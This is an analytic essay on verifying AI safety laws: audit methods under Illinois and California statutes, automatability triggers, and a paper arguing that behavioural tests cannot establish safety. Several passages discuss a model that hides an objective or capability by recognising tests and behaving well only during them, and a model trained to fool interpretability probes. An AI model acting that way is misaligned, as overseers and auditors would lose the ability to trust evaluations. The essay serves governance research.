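Suppose a framework promises a risk assessment before any extensive internal use of a new model. The auditor could list the models in the computing cluster's records, find when staff began using each one widely, and compare that date with the date of the assessment. A developer makes few new models a year, so the auditor could check them all. To check a promise to monitor agents, the auditor could compare the list of agent runs with the list of runs the monitor received. To check a promise to protect weights, the auditor could try to copy them.

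Other parts of the audit depend on interviews and judgement. The Act requires the auditor to examine how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. An organisation chart may show that the head of safety can stop a release, but the auditor would learn more by asking what happened the last time that person objected to one.

The scope of the audit leaves two gaps. The 72-hour reporting duty is in a different section of the Act, so the auditor would check it only through the framework's procedures for handling incidents. The auditor examines whether the developer followed its framework, but the Act does not require an opinion on the framework's quality, so a company that follows a weak framework perfectly could receive a clean report.

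The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents. But the developer may forbid copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. An auditor who cannot take logs away would have to analyse them on the developer's machines and would need some assurance that those machines were not filtering the results, which attestation could partly provide.

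It is also unclear who will do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that the Act requires auditors to be competent but not licensed, and that no professional body can discipline a bad one. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against its stated controls but would have to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI testers have that expertise but usually test models rather than certify compliance. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from a new profession, but the gap they describe is visible in the text of the Act.

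They add that many testing organisations have research relationships with the developers, and call this the one arrangement the Act forbids. That reading seems too strict, because the Act bans a financial interest between the two, and unpaid research would not obviously create one. The Act explicitly lets the developer pay for the audit, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

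### Should rules wait until AI can do the compliance work?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that AI will make many regulatory duties much cheaper to meet. Its two authors, who generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators.

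If so, a legislature that worries about burdening small firms could pass a law now and let it take effect once the compliance work is cheap. O’Keefe and Frazier call such a provision an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting, without authorisation, the weights of a model that would substantially help an untrained person make a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could:

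- determine whether the law covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each;
- do so for at most $10,000 per model, on fair terms for every firm;
- produce a summary that a person could easily review.

These firms could afford the $10,000, because the example covers only models that cost more than $10 million to train. Firms that used an approved tool properly might also face fewer inspections, or a court might presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise.

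The false negative rate would be difficult to establish. By the rule of three, the tool would have to flag every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous before the Secretary could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1%. That many such models are unlikely to exist, and proving that even one is dangerous would require careful trials. Testers could make variants of a few dangerous models, but a tool that recognised one variant would probably recognise the others, so the variants would provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases. The trigger might therefore depend mostly on the Secretary's discretion.

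The danger may also arrive before the tool does. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* acknowledges this and concludes that a trigger's value depends on whether policymakers worry more about regulating too early or too late. A legislature could limit the delay by adding a final date on which the law takes effect even if the trigger has not been met. The EU has used fixed dates alone for a similar purpose. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines before having to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

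Some compliance costs will remain however capable AI becomes. O'Keefe and Frazier cite guarding a data centre, red-teaming that requires people, and a compulsory six-month wait before releasing a model's weights. They therefore disagree with the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects compliance costs to fall almost to zero.

Their strongest reply to sceptics is that a law's present cost is a poor guide to its future cost. If an AI system can collect an auditor's documents, match the dates and test the controls for a few dollars, the objection that small firms cannot afford those checks mostly no longer applies. This reply works well for the first two groups in the table, but for the others a cheaper tool may only produce the wrong evidence faster.

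### What behavioural tests cannot establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make that objection in a position paper from May, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and lacks catastrophic capabilities. Behavioural tests record what a model does while it is being tested, so a model that hides an objective during tests can produce the same record as one without such an objective.

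Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let H mean that the model has a hidden objective and C that it passes every test. Then

odds of H after the tests = odds of H before × P(C given H) / P(C given not H)

If the model always recognises tests and behaves well in them, it passes whether or not it has the objective, so the fraction equals 1 and the tests provide no evidence either way. If it fails to recognise one test in a hundred and misbehaves whenever that happens, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. Someone who began with a 10% suspicion that the model has the objective could then reduce it to about 0.5% if the model passes them all. The critique is therefore strongest for models that almost never mistake a test for real use, and auditors do not know how often a given model makes that mistake.

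Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that each law's evidence would require and the access independent evaluators usually have. They judge SB 53 to have the widest gap of their seven main examples. They also criticise the EU AI Act's requirement that people overseeing a system can "correctly interpret" its output, because the Act does not define how accurate the interpretation must be or how to check it.

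SB 53 requires a developer to publish its approach to risk, follow that approach and avoid misleading statements. The developer does not have to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a company can satisfy a law even if nobody can verify the underlying safety claim, and their criticism applies to that claim. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of the vetoed SB 1047, although SB 53 has penalties of its own.

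Their proposal is to supplement behavioural tests with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

1. An activation probe predicts whether a request involves the behaviour in question, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon.
2. Activation patching changes or removes part of the model's internal computation to find out which parts produce the refusal.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the mechanism emerged during that training.

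An independent verifier would repeat each analysis inside a trusted execution environment, so that the developer could keep its weights secret. Someone other than the developer would set minimum results in advance, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, which means that it scores a randomly chosen case it should detect above one it shouldn't at least 95% of the time. The verifier would have a fixed computing budget, perhaps one day on an NVIDIA H100 chip, and would publish the result even if the analysis failed. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that by 2028 a developer could submit a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind under the EU Act.

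The evidence for probes is promising. In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers had access to the model and examples of deception, which outside auditors usually lack.

The most serious objection is that the certificate could become another weak proxy. A developer might train a model to produce the internal pattern that the probe detects, while another part of the model controlled its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu reply that three kinds of evidence would be harder to fake than one. If a pilot shows that the evidence is unreliable, they want governments to demand narrower safety claims and stop pretending that anyone can verify the broader ones.

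The certificate would also cover less than the paper's title suggests. It would support a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses certain requests in a certain setting, but would not show that the model had no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of the method are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the states' threshold. Models above the threshold, which most need a certificate, are therefore probably still too large for the method.

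Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, so the two papers are compatible when an automated tool flags a model on that basis. They disagree with O'Keefe and Frazier's approach when the tool clears a model, since the model could have hidden the capability during the test. A legislature could accept an automated finding of danger as sufficient to apply the law, but require stronger evidence before exempting a model.

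### The pull towards checkable rules

Regulators have good reasons to like duties that a machine can check, because companies know what to do, inspectors treat them alike, and courts can settle disputes quickly. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, whether outsiders could verify which models the definition covers. But training compute is only a proxy for danger, and O’Keefe and Frazier note that newer reasoning models have weakened the relationship between the two.

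Seth and Sankarapu describe an incentive gradient that favours evidence about surface behaviour, because companies want to release models quickly, governments want their industries to stay competitive, and simple tests are easier to run. Once one law accepts such evidence, later laws are likely to copy it. The researchers present this as plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

New York and Illinois reused California's list of facts for a transparency report. The list includes the developer's website and the languages a model supports, and a regulator could verify every item on it without learning whether the model was safe. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared California's law, SB 53, with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questions whether a law centred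 on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all.

Legislators have evidently not limited themselves to duties that are easy to check. Illinois added an expensive audit that depends partly on judgement, and all three states ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is one of the hardest duties in the table to check.

The bias may do more harm during enforcement. Suppose an agency checks 20 duties, 18 of them from documents, and publishes the percentage each developer passes. A developer with perfect paperwork and two serious failures in managing risk would score 90%. Another that published two reports one day late would score the same. The agency's staff could raise the average score fastest by chasing late reports.

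An agency can reduce this problem by publishing the four groups separately and leaving blank any duty that nobody has been able to verify. It can also automate the document checks and spend the time saved on incidents and risk assessments. Illinois's auditors will have to disclose their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether an auditor tried to copy the weights or only read the policy that forbids copying them.
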